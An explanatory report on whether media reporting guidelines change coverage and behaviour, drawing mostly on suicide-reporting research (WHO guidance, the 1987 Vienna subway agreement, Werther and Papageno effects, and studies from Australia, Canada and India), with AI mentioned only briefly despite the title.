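# Do media reporting guidelines change news coverage and public beliefs about AI?

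## What reporting guidelines are and how their effects are measured

A reporting guideline is written advice, usually voluntary, on how journalists should cover a subject. Health agencies, charities, press councils, academics and journalists have written guidelines on suicide, terrorism, mass killings, health research and climate change. There are now also guidelines on AI, which cover how to describe the systems, how to handle claims that they are conscious, and how to report warnings of catastrophe. People who write guidelines hope to change coverage and, through it, what the public believes or does.

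Much of the measurement concerns suicide, because suicides tend to rise after prominent or detailed reports of one, which researchers call the Werther effect. Stories about people who came through a suicidal crisis seem to have the opposite effect, known as the Papageno effect. *Preventing suicide* (2023), which the World Health Organization produces with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, is the international model for advice on the subject. Two suicide-prevention specialists led the work on this version, the fourth since 2000, and several dozen experts, including a few working journalists, reviewed it. It has six dos and eight don'ts. For instance, journalists should say where readers can find help, and should not describe the method or reduce a death to a single cause. Editors still decide whether a death is newsworthy.

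### Guideline, press code and house style

Nobody has to follow the WHO document, whereas publishers have agreed to follow a press code. In Britain, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee describes the national code in *The Editors' Codebook* (2026) as a "binding contractual commitment" that publishers make to a regulator, the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO). If a publication breaches the code, IPSO can order it to print a correction or the full ruling, and in extreme cases can fine it. The code's clause on suicide tells journalists to avoid excessive detail of the method. Press Gazette reported that IPSO ordered a local newspaper that broke this clause on page four to print the ruling on page four or further forward. In its chapter *Reporting suicide*, the committee says that guidance from Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity, is "not binding but can be helpful".

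A house style rule comes from inside a news organisation, and an editor applies it before the story appears. Some house styles are also used by other organisations, as many American newsrooms do with the Associated Press Stylebook. *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* notes that the stylebook began advising against detail on methods in suicide stories. The Associated Press rule against describing AI as human is also a house style rule.

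Advice can become a rule over time. The British code gained its wording on suicide in 2006 and a separate clause in 2016. IPSO credits this change in reporting partly to charities such as Samaritans and partly to journalists' own recognition of the harm. The difference between advice and rules matters when predicting an effect, because a newsroom can ignore a guideline without consequence. Guidelines therefore depend on persuasion and habit, whereas breaking a code brings a penalty and editors change copy that breaks a style rule.

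### Why newsrooms accept or resist advice

Geegan and Rhein (2026), in *Co-Creating Safe Suicide Reporting Guidelines with Journalists*, interviewed twelve journalists in Kentucky and asked them to criticise a draft guideline. Most had little or no training in reporting suicide and did not know the organisations that issue advice on it. They welcomed specifics about what to avoid but disliked wording in the style of "do this/don't do that", which they felt undermined their professional autonomy. The WHO list uses this format.

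Canadian journalists wrote their own guideline, Mindset, in 2014. Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues (2024) report in *Changes in Media Reporting Quality and Suicides Following National Media Engagement* that the first edition matched health experts' advice on some points, such as leaving out details of methods. But the journalists who wrote it denied that imitative suicide follows media reports, and urged reporters to cover suicides as they cover murders. Partly out of concern about this, Sinyor's group began a campaign of forums and talks with editors and reporters in 2015. Journalists also have duties that conflict with the health experts' advice. A court reporter is supposed to give a full account of an inquest, and the British clause on suicide expressly protects the right to report legal proceedings.

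Researchers therefore separate the text of a guideline from its implementation, which includes the training, newsroom visits, monitoring and feedback used to put it into practice. In *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026) wanted to test whether stronger implementation produced better results. They abandoned the test because they could not tell whether training had taken place when a study did not mention it.

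### The chain from release to behaviour

For a guideline to change readers' behaviour, someone must first release it, and journalists must learn about it and follow it. Researchers measure this last step as adherence, the share of news items that comply with a given recommendation. Readers must then see the changed items, change their beliefs, and act on those new beliefs. If any step fails, the guideline has no effect on the later ones.

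Guidelines often fail at the first step because journalists do not know they exist. *Effectiveness of a Malaysian Media Intervention Workshop* describes a session on safe suicide reporting attended by 30 people, most of whom worked in the media. Nineteen knew that any guidelines existed, and only nine knew that Malaysia had its own. People who accept such an invitation probably know more than colleagues who do not. But not every reporter needs to have read the guidelines. In *Media awards for responsible reporting of suicide*, some Australian journalists knew the principles from their own organisation's code, and one had borrowed the manual from a fellow reporter.

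News outlets do not always follow existing guidelines. *Newspaper Adherence to Media Reporting Guidelines for the Suicide Deaths* examined how ten American newspapers covered two celebrity deaths. None of the newspapers met the threshold for high adherence, and they rarely or never followed six of the fourteen recommendations.

Adherence figures usually give every article the same weight, though a front-page story in a national newspaper reaches far more people than a paragraph in a local one. If ten small papers comply and the largest does not, adherence may rise substantially while most readers see no change. What readers see also depends on the overall mix of stories. After the Canadian campaign, many individual features of suicide coverage improved, yet when Sinyor and colleagues classified 3,065 articles from 2020 and 2021, 55% still centred on a death or an attempt and fewer than 4%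 on survival.

A guideline's effect can shrink quickly between journalists and readers, and if it is zero at one step, it is zero at every later step. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 journalists know of a guideline, and half of those 30 write differently because of it. If each journalist writes one story, 15 stories in 100 change. If the stories have equal audiences and one in five readers of a changed story forms a new belief, that is 3 readers in 100. If one in ten of those readers acts on the belief, that is 3 readers in 1,000.

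A study of behaviour needs far more data than a study of news content, which helps explain why, of the fifteen studies Scotti Requena and colleagues collected, fourteen measured adherence and only three measured suicides. A change in behaviour is also weak evidence that a guideline worked if nobody has checked whether news coverage changed too. In *News for life*, Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr point out that this check is missing for Vienna's 1987 guidelines on reporting subway suicides.

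### Study designs

The simplest design is the before-and-after study. Researchers collect articles from before and after the guideline, and coders mark whether each article follows each recommendation. Sinyor and colleagues did this with 450 Toronto articles from before the campaign and 218 from after it. The share mentioning a suicide method in the text fell from 52.7% to 17.9%. This design can establish that coverage changed, but not why. Over the same period, the share of articles about a specific person's death or suicidality fell from 78.2% to 34.4%. A method was therefore relevant to fewer articles, so some of the improvement may be due to the change in subject.

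Existing trends cause a similar problem. If adherence is rising by half a percentage point a month for reasons unrelated to a guideline, it might go from 30% to 36% in the year before the guideline and from 36% to 42% in the year after. The yearly averages would be 33% and 39%, and a before-and-after study would report an 18% relative improvement even though the guideline had no effect. All fourteen adherence studies in the review by Scotti Requena and colleagues use a before-and-after design.

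An interrupted time series deals with the trend by using many measurements. The analyst fits a line to the period before the intervention, extends it forward as an estimate of what would otherwise have happened, and checks how far the later measurements depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate this with Italy's 2005 ban on smoking in public places. They had 59 monthly counts of hospital admissions for acute coronary events, and after the ban admissions dropped by 11% relative to the expected level. The usual model, for one intervention, is:

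outcome = b0 + b1 × time + b2 × after + b3 × time since the intervention

Here b0 is the starting level, b1 is the existing trend, and "after" is 0 before the intervention and 1 from then on. The coefficient b2 is the sudden change in level, and b3 is the change in the trend's slope. In the imaginary case above, a guideline that raised adherence overnight from 36% to 46% would give a b2 of 10 points, and one that doubled the monthly gain would give a b3 of half a point. Lopez Bernal and colleagues urge analysts to decide in advance what shape of effect they expect, because choosing the best-fitting one afterwards makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

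This design cannot separate the effect of the intervention from the effects of other events at about the same time. Italian hospitals, for example, were also introducing a new diagnostic test. Mindset, a Canadian guideline, was released a few months before the actor Robin Williams died, and Sinyor and colleagues had to repeat their analysis without the articles about him.

A control group helps separate the effect of guidelines from that of outside events, which should affect both groups. In 2019 Arendt and colleagues invited 63 German newsrooms to online training in suicide reporting; 22 took part, and the 41 that declined served as the comparison. If, for example, harmful detail fell from 50% to 40% of stories in trained newsrooms and from 50% to 43% in the others, the training could account for about three points of the ten-point fall. But the newsrooms chose whether to take part, and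 editors who accept training may have been about to improve anyway.

A randomised trial decides by chance who receives an intervention. *Understanding innovations in journalistic practice*, by Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, reports such a trial with 1,689 political reporters at 82 American newspapers during the 2014 election campaign. Some reporters received letters and emails presenting fact-checking as prestigious and true to the ideals of journalism. Others received messages saying that readers wanted it, and a control group received nothing. The appeal to professional values increased coverage that mentioned fact-checking, while the appeal to reader demand had no significant effect. This is the strongest evidence here on what changes newsroom practice, but it has limitations. Only fifty of the reporters mentioned fact-checking. The researchers counted keywords because their coders could not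 agree well enough on when a reporter had actually checked a claim. They also could not rule out that reporters who got the letters had influenced colleagues who did not, so comparing whole newspapers would be safer. Trials of this kind also measure only what newspapers publish, not how it affects readers' beliefs.

Researchers can measure effects on beliefs with experiments on readers. They might randomly assign volunteers to read either a story in which a chatbot "wants" to help its users or the same story in neutral wording, then ask everyone whether the chatbot has feelings. A difference between the groups would show that the wording affected their answers, but not that any newspaper will adopt the neutral wording or that the effect would last through a month of ordinary news. Experiments can also test effects on writers. Arendt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which journalism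 students who saw material about suicide guidelines, especially a video, then wrote better stories.

### Risk ratios, ceilings and uncertainty

Studies of adherence often report a risk ratio, which is the share of items with a given feature after the guideline divided by the share before. A ratio of 1 means no change. If adherence rises from 30% to 40%, the ratio is 40/30, or 1.33, and ten more items in every hundred comply. A rise from 60% to 80% gives the same ratio, but twenty more items in every hundred comply.

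The same percentage-point gain produces a larger ratio when the starting share is lower. The share of Toronto articles that listed community resources rose from 1.1% to 28.0%, a ratio of about 25. Sinyor and colleagues call this figure an odds ratio, but it is the ratio of the two shares. The same 27-point gain from a starting share of 30% would have given a ratio of 1.9.

High bases have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. If 95% of articles already comply, perfect compliance gives a ratio of only 1.05. Sensationalistic reporting appeared in 2.2% of the Toronto articles before the campaign and 1.4% after it, so adherence rose from 97.8% to 98.6%, a ratio of 1.01. The ratio for violations is 0.62, a fall of more than a third, but it comes from only ten articles before the campaign and three after it. A ratio close to 1 may therefore mean that newsrooms ignored the advice or that they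 were already following it, and readers need the base to tell which.

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. With 100 articles in each period, a rise from 30% to 40% is a ratio of 1.33, with an interval of roughly 0.91 to 1.96. That interval includes 1, which means no change. With 1,000 articles in each period, the interval narrows to 1.18 to 1.51. Reviewers who pool several studies also report I², the percentage of the variation between results that is beyond what chance would produce. Scotti Requena and colleagues treat 25% as low, 50% as moderate and 75% as high. When I² is high, the pooled average may be a poor guide to what a guideline would do in any one country.

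## Vienna's 1987 guidelines on reporting subway suicides

The best-known evidence that a reporting guideline can save lives is a before-and-after comparison from Vienna. Suicides on the city's subway, which opened in 1978, rose steeply from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention gave the press guidelines on reporting these deaths, and subway suicides and attempts fell sharply within months. Mestas and Arendt (2023), in *A Longitudinal Dynamic Perspective on Quality in Journalism*, still call the evaluation of this campaign "seminal".

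The counts come from papers that Elmar Etzersdorfer, Gernot Sonneck and others published from 1992 onwards, including one by Etzersdorfer and Sonneck in 1998. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Cox, Owens and colleagues, 2013) treats these papers as a single study. It reports nine suicides and ten attempts on the subway in the first half of 1987, and two suicides and one attempt in the second half. Suicides and attempts together fell by 84%, from 19 to 3. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) puts the fall in suicides at 75%, close to the 78% fall in the 2013 paper's figures for suicides alone.

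Besides sending out the guidelines, the working group held discussions with the media, which according to Sonneck and colleagues ended in an agreement not to report individual cases of suicide. The guidelines themselves allowed short reports or none. WHO's advice leaves editors to decide whether a death is newsworthy, whereas Viennese editors agreed in effect that these deaths were not. Vienna is therefore mainly evidence about the effect of not reporting suicides, and is weaker evidence on whether a carefully worded story is safer than a careless one.

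### The analysis of all Austria

In 2007 Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck looked for an effect on suicides beyond the subway. Their interrupted time series, which Cox and colleagues include in their review, covers all suicides in Austria from 1946/47 to 2004/05 and subway suicides from 1982/83. They used linear regression and an ARIMA model, which accounts for how one year's figure helps predict the next. Otherwise, a run of high or low years can look like stronger evidence than it is.

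They estimated that Austria had 81 fewer suicides a year after the guidelines than the earlier pattern predicted. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 fewer to 149 fewer, so the data favour some reduction but leave its size very uncertain. The subway cannot account for a reduction of 81, because even at the rate of early 1987 it would have had only 18 suicides a year. If the estimate is right, most of the people who survived would otherwise have died outside the subway. That is possible, since the agreement covered suicides in general, but it fits poorly with Sonneck's own earlier conclusion in *Subway-Suicide in Vienna (1980-1990)*. After surveying all the reports of suicide in the two largest Austrian dailies, Sonneck concluded that any influence they had was substantial only for particular methods.

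Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck also divided the country into three areas according to how much of the population the cooperating newspapers reached. Most of the national reduction came from the area where those newspapers reached the most people, as one would expect if the change in coverage was responsible.

On the subway they found a sudden drop and a change in slope, both highly significant. The change in slope deserves less weight than its significance suggests, because only five of the 23 yearly points come before the guidelines, and most of those five lie on the climb towards the peak. A line through them keeps rising and by 2005 would predict an absurd number of deaths, so almost any real series would have departed from it.

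### The Werther effect

The case for the guidelines rests on the Werther effect. The American sociologist David Phillips coined the term in 1974, when he found that suicides rose after the *New York Times* ran stories about them. The name comes from Goethe's 1774 novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose hero's suicide was reportedly copied by young men across Europe. Émile Durkheim had argued in 1897 that imitation was too rare to affect a society's suicide rate, and he thought it useless to ban stories about suicide (Domaradzki, 2021, *The Werther Effect, the Papageno Effect or No Effect?*).

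*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways a report might contribute to another death. Readers may identify with the person who died, or come to see suicide as an acceptable way to deal with difficulties. They may also learn of a method, or think of it more readily during a crisis. This last explanation fits Vienna well, because the subway was new and each story reminded readers that people had died there.

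Reviewers who count studies get very different results. Of the 108 papers that Domaradzki reviewed, 69 (64%) reported a harmful effect, 16 found none and four found a protective one. An earlier review of 55 studies by the sociologist Steven Stack found a Werther effect in 36% of them. Such counts depend on which studies the reviewer includes, and they give a small, weak study the same weight as a large one.

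Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues instead pooled effect sizes in a meta-analysis for the *BMJ*. They found 31 usable studies and based their main results on the 20 they judged to have a moderate risk of bias, because the other 11 had a serious risk. They used the rate ratio, which here compares the number of suicides after the reports with the number expected without them.

| Reporting and outcome | Studies | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Median follow-up | I² |
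|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity suicide; all suicides | 14 | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 28 days | 83.5% |
| Celebrity suicide; suicides by the same method | 11 | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 28 days | 72.1% |
| One more article on suicide of any kind; all suicides | 5 | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 1 day | 0.02% |

After a celebrity's suicide, suicides were about 13% higher than expected. The increase was larger for entertainers (17%) than for other well-known people (8%), a group that included regional politicians whom few readers would have recognised. The 13% estimate may be too high, since studies that found little or no change seem to be missing from the literature, perhaps because nobody published them. In addition, three of the 14 studies concerned Robin Williams, and the estimate fell to 10% when the researchers dropped all but the best of these three.

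The result for general reporting is close to no effect, but it is not directly comparable with the other two. It measures the effect of one additional article, usually over a single day, whereas a celebrity's death leads to many articles, and those studies measured the effect over about a month. If the effect compounds, ten additional articles would mean about 2% more suicides, with an interval from 3% fewer to 8% more. The five studies of general reporting also counted every article that mentioned suicide, including those that might help readers, so harmful and protective effects could have cancelled out.

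None of the studies in the meta-analysis sorted articles by whether they followed the guidelines. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues nevertheless call guidelines the best available intervention against imitation. This is a reasonable inference. If deaths by the same method rise after reports that name it, reports that don't name it should do less harm. But the pooled figures do not test this. The figures also leave out cases much like Vienna's, because the researchers excluded studies of newly emerging methods that had previously accounted for under 5% of suicides.

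Mestas and Arendt had coders assess the quality of 14,638 articles about suicide from nineteenth-century Austrian newspapers. The coders looked for details of the method and place, personal details that invite identification, and prominent display. A large quantity of low-quality reporting predicted a rise in that year's suicide rate, but a year with more suicides also gives newspapers more of them to report. An experiment could separate the effect of reporting on suicides from the effect of suicides on reporting, but Mestas and Arendt note that ethical concerns make experiments on the Werther effect very rare.

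### The Papageno effect

Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues (2010), in *Role of media reports in completed and prevented suicide*, named the protective effect of some media reports after Papageno in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Papageno is about to take his own life when three boys remind him of other ways to deal with his situation. The researchers collected 497 items about suicide from the 11 largest Austrian newspapers in the first half of 2005 and coded each one for features that guidelines describe as harmful or helpful. For the region where each item's newspaper circulated, they compared the suicide rate in the week from publication with the rate in an earlier week.

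A statistical procedure sorted the items into four groups. One group, about 9% of the total, consisted mostly of stories about people who had considered suicide but found another way to cope. This was the only group whose publication was followed by a fall in suicide rates on average. The correlation between membership in this group and the outcome was −0.11, so membership accounted for roughly 1% of the variation.

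Suicides tended to rise after articles that quoted experts or gave contact details for a support service, although guidelines recommend both. Niederkrotenthaler, Voracek and colleagues suggest that articles quoting experts often also contained sensational material, such as talk of a suicide "epidemic". After adjusting for other features, the link with expert opinion largely disappeared and the link with contact details was no longer statistically significant. Newspapers may also print helpline numbers when they are already covering a run of deaths. But a similar explanation could undermine the Papageno result, since editors may prefer hopeful stories in weeks with fewer suicides.

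The findings also call for caution on statistical grounds. The researchers tested more than 40 features, so about two should have passed the usual significance threshold by chance, though about ten did. Articles that appeared in the same region on the same day shared the same outcome, so the 490 articles carry less information than 490 independent observations would.

A larger test came from a 2017 song by the American rapper Logic about a caller to a suicide helpline who decides to live. The Medical University of Vienna reported in 2021 that during the 34 days when the song got the most attention, the US helpline received 9,915 more calls than expected, an increase of 6.9%, and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a decrease of 5.5%. The extra calls make it more plausible that the song reduced suicides, because they suggest how it could have done so. But there was no comparison group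 that had not heard the song, and few news stories reach people in the way a hit song does.

### Whether the guidelines caused the fall

Nobody systematically coded newspaper coverage in Vienna in 1987, a gap that Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr criticize. Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck partly filled it with their 2007 analysis, which found significant changes in both the amount and the quality of coverage. In 1988 the press did not report a single subway suicide. It is therefore fairly safe to say that coverage changed.

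It is harder to show that coverage had been driving the deaths. Belur, Sherry and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* that the 1994 study found no significant association between clusters of subway suicides and media reports. If single stories had prompted imitation, we would expect deaths to cluster after them. With so few deaths, the study could easily have missed a real pattern, and constant coverage might have raised the risk steadily without producing clusters. Still, this was the most direct check available, and it did not support the theory. Belur and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot confirm causality.

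Another problem is that the working group stepped in at a peak, and more ordinary figures tend to follow extreme ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the underlying risk had been the same throughout 1987, the acts were independent of one another, and nobody had picked the year for its high numbers, a split as uneven as 19 acts and 3 would occur less than once in a thousand years, and a split of nine deaths and two about once in 15. But the acts weren't independent if some were imitations, and the year was picked for its high numbers, since they were the reason the working group acted.

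The peak looks even more unusual when compared with the long-run average. *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations* (2012) reports 185 suicides and 107 attempts on the Vienna subway between 1979 and 2009, or about six suicides a year. Suicides ran at three times this rate in the first half of 1987 and at two-thirds of it in the second half. The guidelines may have caused the drop, but suicides may also have been about to fall without them.

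Defenders of the guidelines reply that the fall lasted. Sonneck and colleagues found that it had held for five years, and in the later count the numbers stayed low until the end of 1996. This rules out a chance dip lasting half a year. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that the earlier deaths were a temporary spike, because the numbers would also have stayed low after a spike that ended on its own. However, no comparable spike followed in nine and a half years, and this does count in the guidelines' favour, because without the agreement any cluster of deaths could have brought back the dramatic coverage.

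Vienna also had no control group, because the agreement covered every station at once. Cox and colleagues consider the evidence for media guidelines weaker than the evidence for physical barriers. On the Hong Kong underground, after one operator put doors along its platform edges, suicides at its stations fell from 38 in five years to seven in the next five, while suicides at another operator's stations went from 13 to 15. A citywide cause should have reduced suicides at both operators' stations.

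Other changes could therefore have played a part. *Predictors of suicide and suicide attempt in subway stations* found that the number of deaths at a station varied most with the type of train, and the number of attempts with crowding and with whether drug users met there. New trains or different policing might have affected the figures, but such gradual changes would not explain a sudden drop in one half-year. Other causes are harder to rule out for the national estimate. Austria's suicide rate had been rising slowly and began a long decline at about this time, so in an analysis that looks for a break in 1987, the effect of anything that helped reverse the trend, including better treatment for depression, would look like an effect of the guidelines.

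The regional pattern is the best answer to this objection. For better treatment to explain it, treatment would have to have improved mainly where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. That could happen, since there are only three areas and they may differ in many ways, such as how urban they are or how good their hospitals are. But a separate Austrian case also suggests that newspaper coverage affects suicides. *A Dose-Response Relationship Between Imitational Suicides and Newspaper Distribution*, by Etzersdorfer, Voracek and Sonneck, examined the three weeks after the country's largest newspaper, which reached almost half the population, heavily covered a celebrity's suicide. Suicides by one method increased, and they increased most in the regions where the paper sold best. Differences in distribution explained 40% of the variation between regions. Slow changes in health care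 or the economy could not plausibly explain this over so short a period.

The national figures are also relevant to whether people deterred from subway suicide by the lack of coverage died by suicide in another place or by another method. If all of them had, total suicides would not have fallen. The national total did fall, but a change of a few deaths a year would be too small to detect in it.

The agreement probably reduced suicides on the subway. The drop was sudden, it came when coverage changed, and imitation is well enough established elsewhere to make the link believable. It is unknown how much of the 84% drop the agreement caused, and the estimate that it saved 81 lives a year across Austria is much less certain. The circumstances were also unusual. A few newspapers dominated the Austrian market, so their editors could change what most readers saw, and they gave up little by leaving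 out the deaths of private people. They could not have ignored the suicide of a film star, and the evidence of harm is strongest for stories of that kind.

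## Fifteen studies of suicide reporting guidelines in eleven countries

Most guidelines, unlike the agreement in Vienna, accept that newspapers will report some suicides and advise them on how to do it. In February 2026 Scotti Requena and colleagues published the first meta-analysis of whether this advice works. On average, coverage improved after a guideline came out. The clearest changes were that more articles gave accurate information about suicide and fewer described the method. Only three studies looked at suicides themselves, too few to show whether guidelines prevent them.

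### How the researchers chose and pooled the studies

The reviewers searched five research databases and Google Scholar with English search terms, and asked other specialists for missing studies. They screened 4,017 records, read 41 papers in full and kept 15. These cover Australia, Austria, Canada, Guyana, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Slovenia, South Korea, Spain and the United States. Two of the three studies of suicides also measured the quality of coverage. Some studies examined coverage from the day the guidelines were released, while one in South Korea started with coverage from eight and a half years later.

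National guidelines differ in their wording, so the researchers matched each recommendation to the closest of the WHO's fourteen recommendations. They left out the WHO's reminder that the subject can affect journalists themselves, because no study measured it. When several of a study's measures matched the same WHO recommendation, they picked one of those measures at random.

The result can depend on whether coders count any mention of a suicide method or only detailed descriptions. In Toronto, the share of articles mentioning a method fell by about two-thirds, but the share describing one in detail rose from 12.0% to 17.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. The risk ratio for adherence is 1.74 for any mention and 0.94 for detailed descriptions.

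The researchers averaged the national results with a random-effects model, which allows the effect of guidelines to vary by country. In the table, a ratio above 1 indicates an improvement.

| WHO recommendation | Studies | Risk ratio (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say where to find help | 8 | 3.48 (0.92 to 13.10) | 95.3% |
| Report stories of coping and seeking help | 7 | 2.04 (0.83 to 5.03) | 79.3% |
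| Take particular care with celebrity suicides | 5 | 1.79 (0.82 to 3.91) | 99.7% |
| Educate the public with accurate facts | 13 | 1.56 (1.30 to 1.88) | 20.6% |
| Don't describe the method | 12 | 1.33 (1.15 to 1.53) | 79.8% |
| Don't reduce the cause to one factor | 10 | 1.16 (1.02 to 1.33) | 86.1% |
| Don't name or give details of the location | 7 | 1.12 (0.90 to 1.38) | 77.8% |
| Don't sensationalise, romanticise or normalise suicide | 11 | 1.12 (0.98 to 1.29) | 98.8% |
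| Don't use sensational language in headlines | 12 | 1.06 (0.99 to 1.13) | 60.1% |
| Take care when interviewing bereaved people or those with experience of suicide | 5 | 1.03 (1.00 to 1.06) | 41.9% |
| Don't use photographs, recordings or social media links | 11 | 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04) | 92.0% |
| Don't make it the top story or repeat it unduly | 6 | 0.98 (0.78 to 1.12) | 92.8% |
| Don't report details of a suicide note | 6 | 0.96 (0.93 to 1.00) | 40.5% |

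The researchers judge that adherence improved for three recommendations: educating the public, leaving out the method and not reducing the cause to one factor. The paper's abstract incorrectly gives the number of studies on single causes as 0, while the full results give 10. The interval for prominence also looks like a misprint, because the risk ratio of 0.98 is not midway between its limits on a logarithmic scale, as it should be.

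With thirteen recommendations to test, at least one would pass the usual significance threshold about half the time even if guidelines had no effect. The results on educating the public and on methods are much too strong to dismiss this way, but the result on single causes only just passes. Tests also found signs of small-study effects for single causes (p = 0.002) and headlines (p = 0.012), meaning that the less precise studies found larger improvements. This often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

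Two recent studies found the opposite of the average result. In Toronto, the share of articles giving a simplistic reason for a suicide rose from 8.7% to 20.6%. *Progress towards prevention of suicide in India by improving print media reporting* (Armstrong, Haregu and colleagues, 2025) reported that single-cause explanations in Tamil Nadu rose from 53.4% to 70.7%. Guidelines probably don't reliably improve this part of coverage.

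If the studies are treated as equally precise, the ratio in a new country would likely fall roughly between 1.05 and 2.3 for educating the public, and between 0.8 and 2.3 for leaving out the method. A country that adopts a guideline could therefore expect more educational content, but might see no improvement in how often reports leave out the method.

### Concrete prohibitions and matters of judgement

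The table doesn't show that journalists follow concrete prohibitions, such as not naming the method, more readily than advice that calls for judgement, such as avoiding sensationalism. Coverage improved on leaving out the method but not on leaving out photographs and suicide notes, which is just as concrete. The largest of the three clear improvements was in educating the public, advice so vague that coders have to interpret it.

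Ceiling effects explain part of this. In Tamil Nadu, 90.5% of articales already left out details of suicide notes before India had guidelines, so perfect compliance would have produced a ratio of only 1.10. But ceiling effects do not explain the result for photographs, which appeared in 28.0% of Tamil Nadu articles before the guidelines and 35.4% after. In Australia, pictures of the scene or method fell from 13.5% to 4.1% of the items coders could rate. The two measures are not identical, but they suggest that the average of 0.99 combines changes in opposite directions.

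When adherence starts low, by contrast, a small gain produces a large ratio. The share of Tamil Nadu articles that reported the method fell from 92.7% to 86.5%, so adherence rose from 7.3% to 13.5%. That is a ratio of 1.85, higher than Toronto's 1.74, even though adherence rose by six percentage points in Tamil Nadu and 35 in Toronto.

Newsrooms may instead follow the advice that requires the least work and loses them the fewest readers. Adding a helpline number takes one line, and it became more common in Toronto, Australia, Tamil Nadu and Guyana. The increases ranged from less than threefold in Australia to about 25-fold in Toronto, which is partly why the average for help information has such a wide interval. Photographs, however, attract readers. Indian journalists interviewed for *It's a battle for eyeballs and suicide is clickbait* described using suicide stories to win an audience.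 Nobody has tested this explanation, and it fits less well with the fall in descriptions of methods, which reporters also include because they interest readers.

### Newsroom visits in Australia

Scotti Requena and colleagues could not measure implementation, but they suspect it explains much of the difference between countries. They report that a 2012 systematic review found mixed evidence on guidelines, with better results where media professionals took part throughout. Australia is their main example.

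In 1999 the Australian government set up Mindframe, a programme to improve coverage of suicide and mental illness. In 2002 the government released a guideline that journalists had helped develop. Between February 2003 and August 2007 the Hunter Institute of Mental Health, which ran the project, made 277 visits to 125 newspapers and broadcasters. It also sent out materials, answered questions and followed up. In *Reach, Awareness and Uptake of Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide*, Skehan and Greenhalgh found that many media professionals knew about the guidelines, supported them and used them.

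*The Media Monitoring Project* (Pirkis, Blood and colleagues, 2008) compared newspaper, radio and television items from 2000/01 and 2006/07. Coders answered nine questions about each item, using roughly 400 items from each period, and the median score rose from 57.1% to 75.0%. Inappropriate language, such as "suicide epidemic", fell from 41.7% of rated items to 6.1%, and detailed discussion of the method fell from 49.6% to 14.0%. Information on help services rose from 6.5% to 17.7%. Inappropriate placement, such as on the front page, became slightly more common, but the change was not significant.

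The most dramatic reported change was in references to the dead person's celebrity, which fell from 91.2% of relevant items in 2000/01 to 13.7% in 2006/07. Scotti Requena and colleagues cite this fall as a possible benefit of involving the media. But coders considered the question relevant to only 34 items in the earlier period and 204 in the later one, and Pirkis and colleagues themselves warn that many of the 204 may not have been about celebrities. The percentages correspond to 31 and 28 items. As a share of all the items coders rated, these references barely changed, from 7.5% to 7.0%.

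With the same check, detailed discussion of the suicide method still declined, from about 28% of all rated items in the earlier period to 9% in the later one. However, three people coded the earlier items and thirteen coded the later ones, so some differences may come from the coding.

Pirkis and colleagues also tested whether the visits themselves affected coverage. On most questions, items from outlets visited once scored better than items from unvisited outlets. But every item from 2000/01 counts as unvisited, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later coverage, which makes the evidence weaker. If visits worked, outlets with more visits should have scored better still, but only 19 outlets received more than one, and their scores showed no clear pattern.

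### Competing guidelines in Canada

Canada had less cooperation at first. The Canadian Psychiatric Association published guidelines in 2009. For *Changes in Suicide Reporting Quality and Deaths in Ontario Following Publication*, Sinyor's group coded 988 articles that 12 Canadian publications ran between 2002 and 2015. Ten harmful features became less common after the guidelines, including front-page placement, single-cause explanations and depictions of methods. Messages of hope became four times as common. Coverage improved even though, according to the researchers, the association may have done only a modest amount to spread the guidelines.

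Some journalists objected to the psychiatrists' approach. In September 2009, the Globe and Mail ran a column headlined "Burying the story won't stop suicide". The journalists' own guide, Mindset, came out in 2014. Sinyor and colleagues compared the eight months after its release with the same months of the previous year. No harmful feature became less common. Articles more often described methods in detail, gave simplistic reasons and sensationalised the death. They also more often mentioned alternatives to suicide and warning signs.

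The two sides then began to work together. One of Mindset's main authors joined the team that updated the psychiatrists' guidelines in 2018, and members of Sinyor's group advised on a later edition of Mindset. That edition no longer denies that imitation happens, and it calls contagion "a clinical concern supported by robust evidence". *Good News?* (Whitley and Careau, 2025) describes the current version as the joint work of journalists and mental health experts, distributed to newsrooms and journalism schools across the country.

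Most of the improvement in Toronto's coverage appeared after late 2018, once the advice had become consistent. The share of articles mentioning warning signs, for instance, rose from 0.9% before the campaign to 34.9%. Sinyor and colleagues suspect that cooperation caused the improvement. The timing fits, but they cannot separate the effect of cooperation from the effects of the forums and talks, or of a broader change in how Canadians discussed mental health. Simplistic explanations also became more common despite the agreement.

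### English and Tamil newspapers in India

India's press council adopted the WHO guidelines in 2019. Armstrong and colleagues compared 1,681 suicide articles from 2016 with 512 from 2023 in nine of the most widely read daily newspapers in Tamil Nadu. Two English-language papers made most of the progress. The share of suicide articles that mentioned the method fell from 85.7% to 14.3% at The Hindu and from 90.0% to 31.3% at the New Indian Express. No Tamil-language paper improved much.

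These two papers published only 9% of the 2023 articles but half of those that left out the method. At the other seven papers, the share of articles that left out the method rose only from 6.5% to 7.5%.

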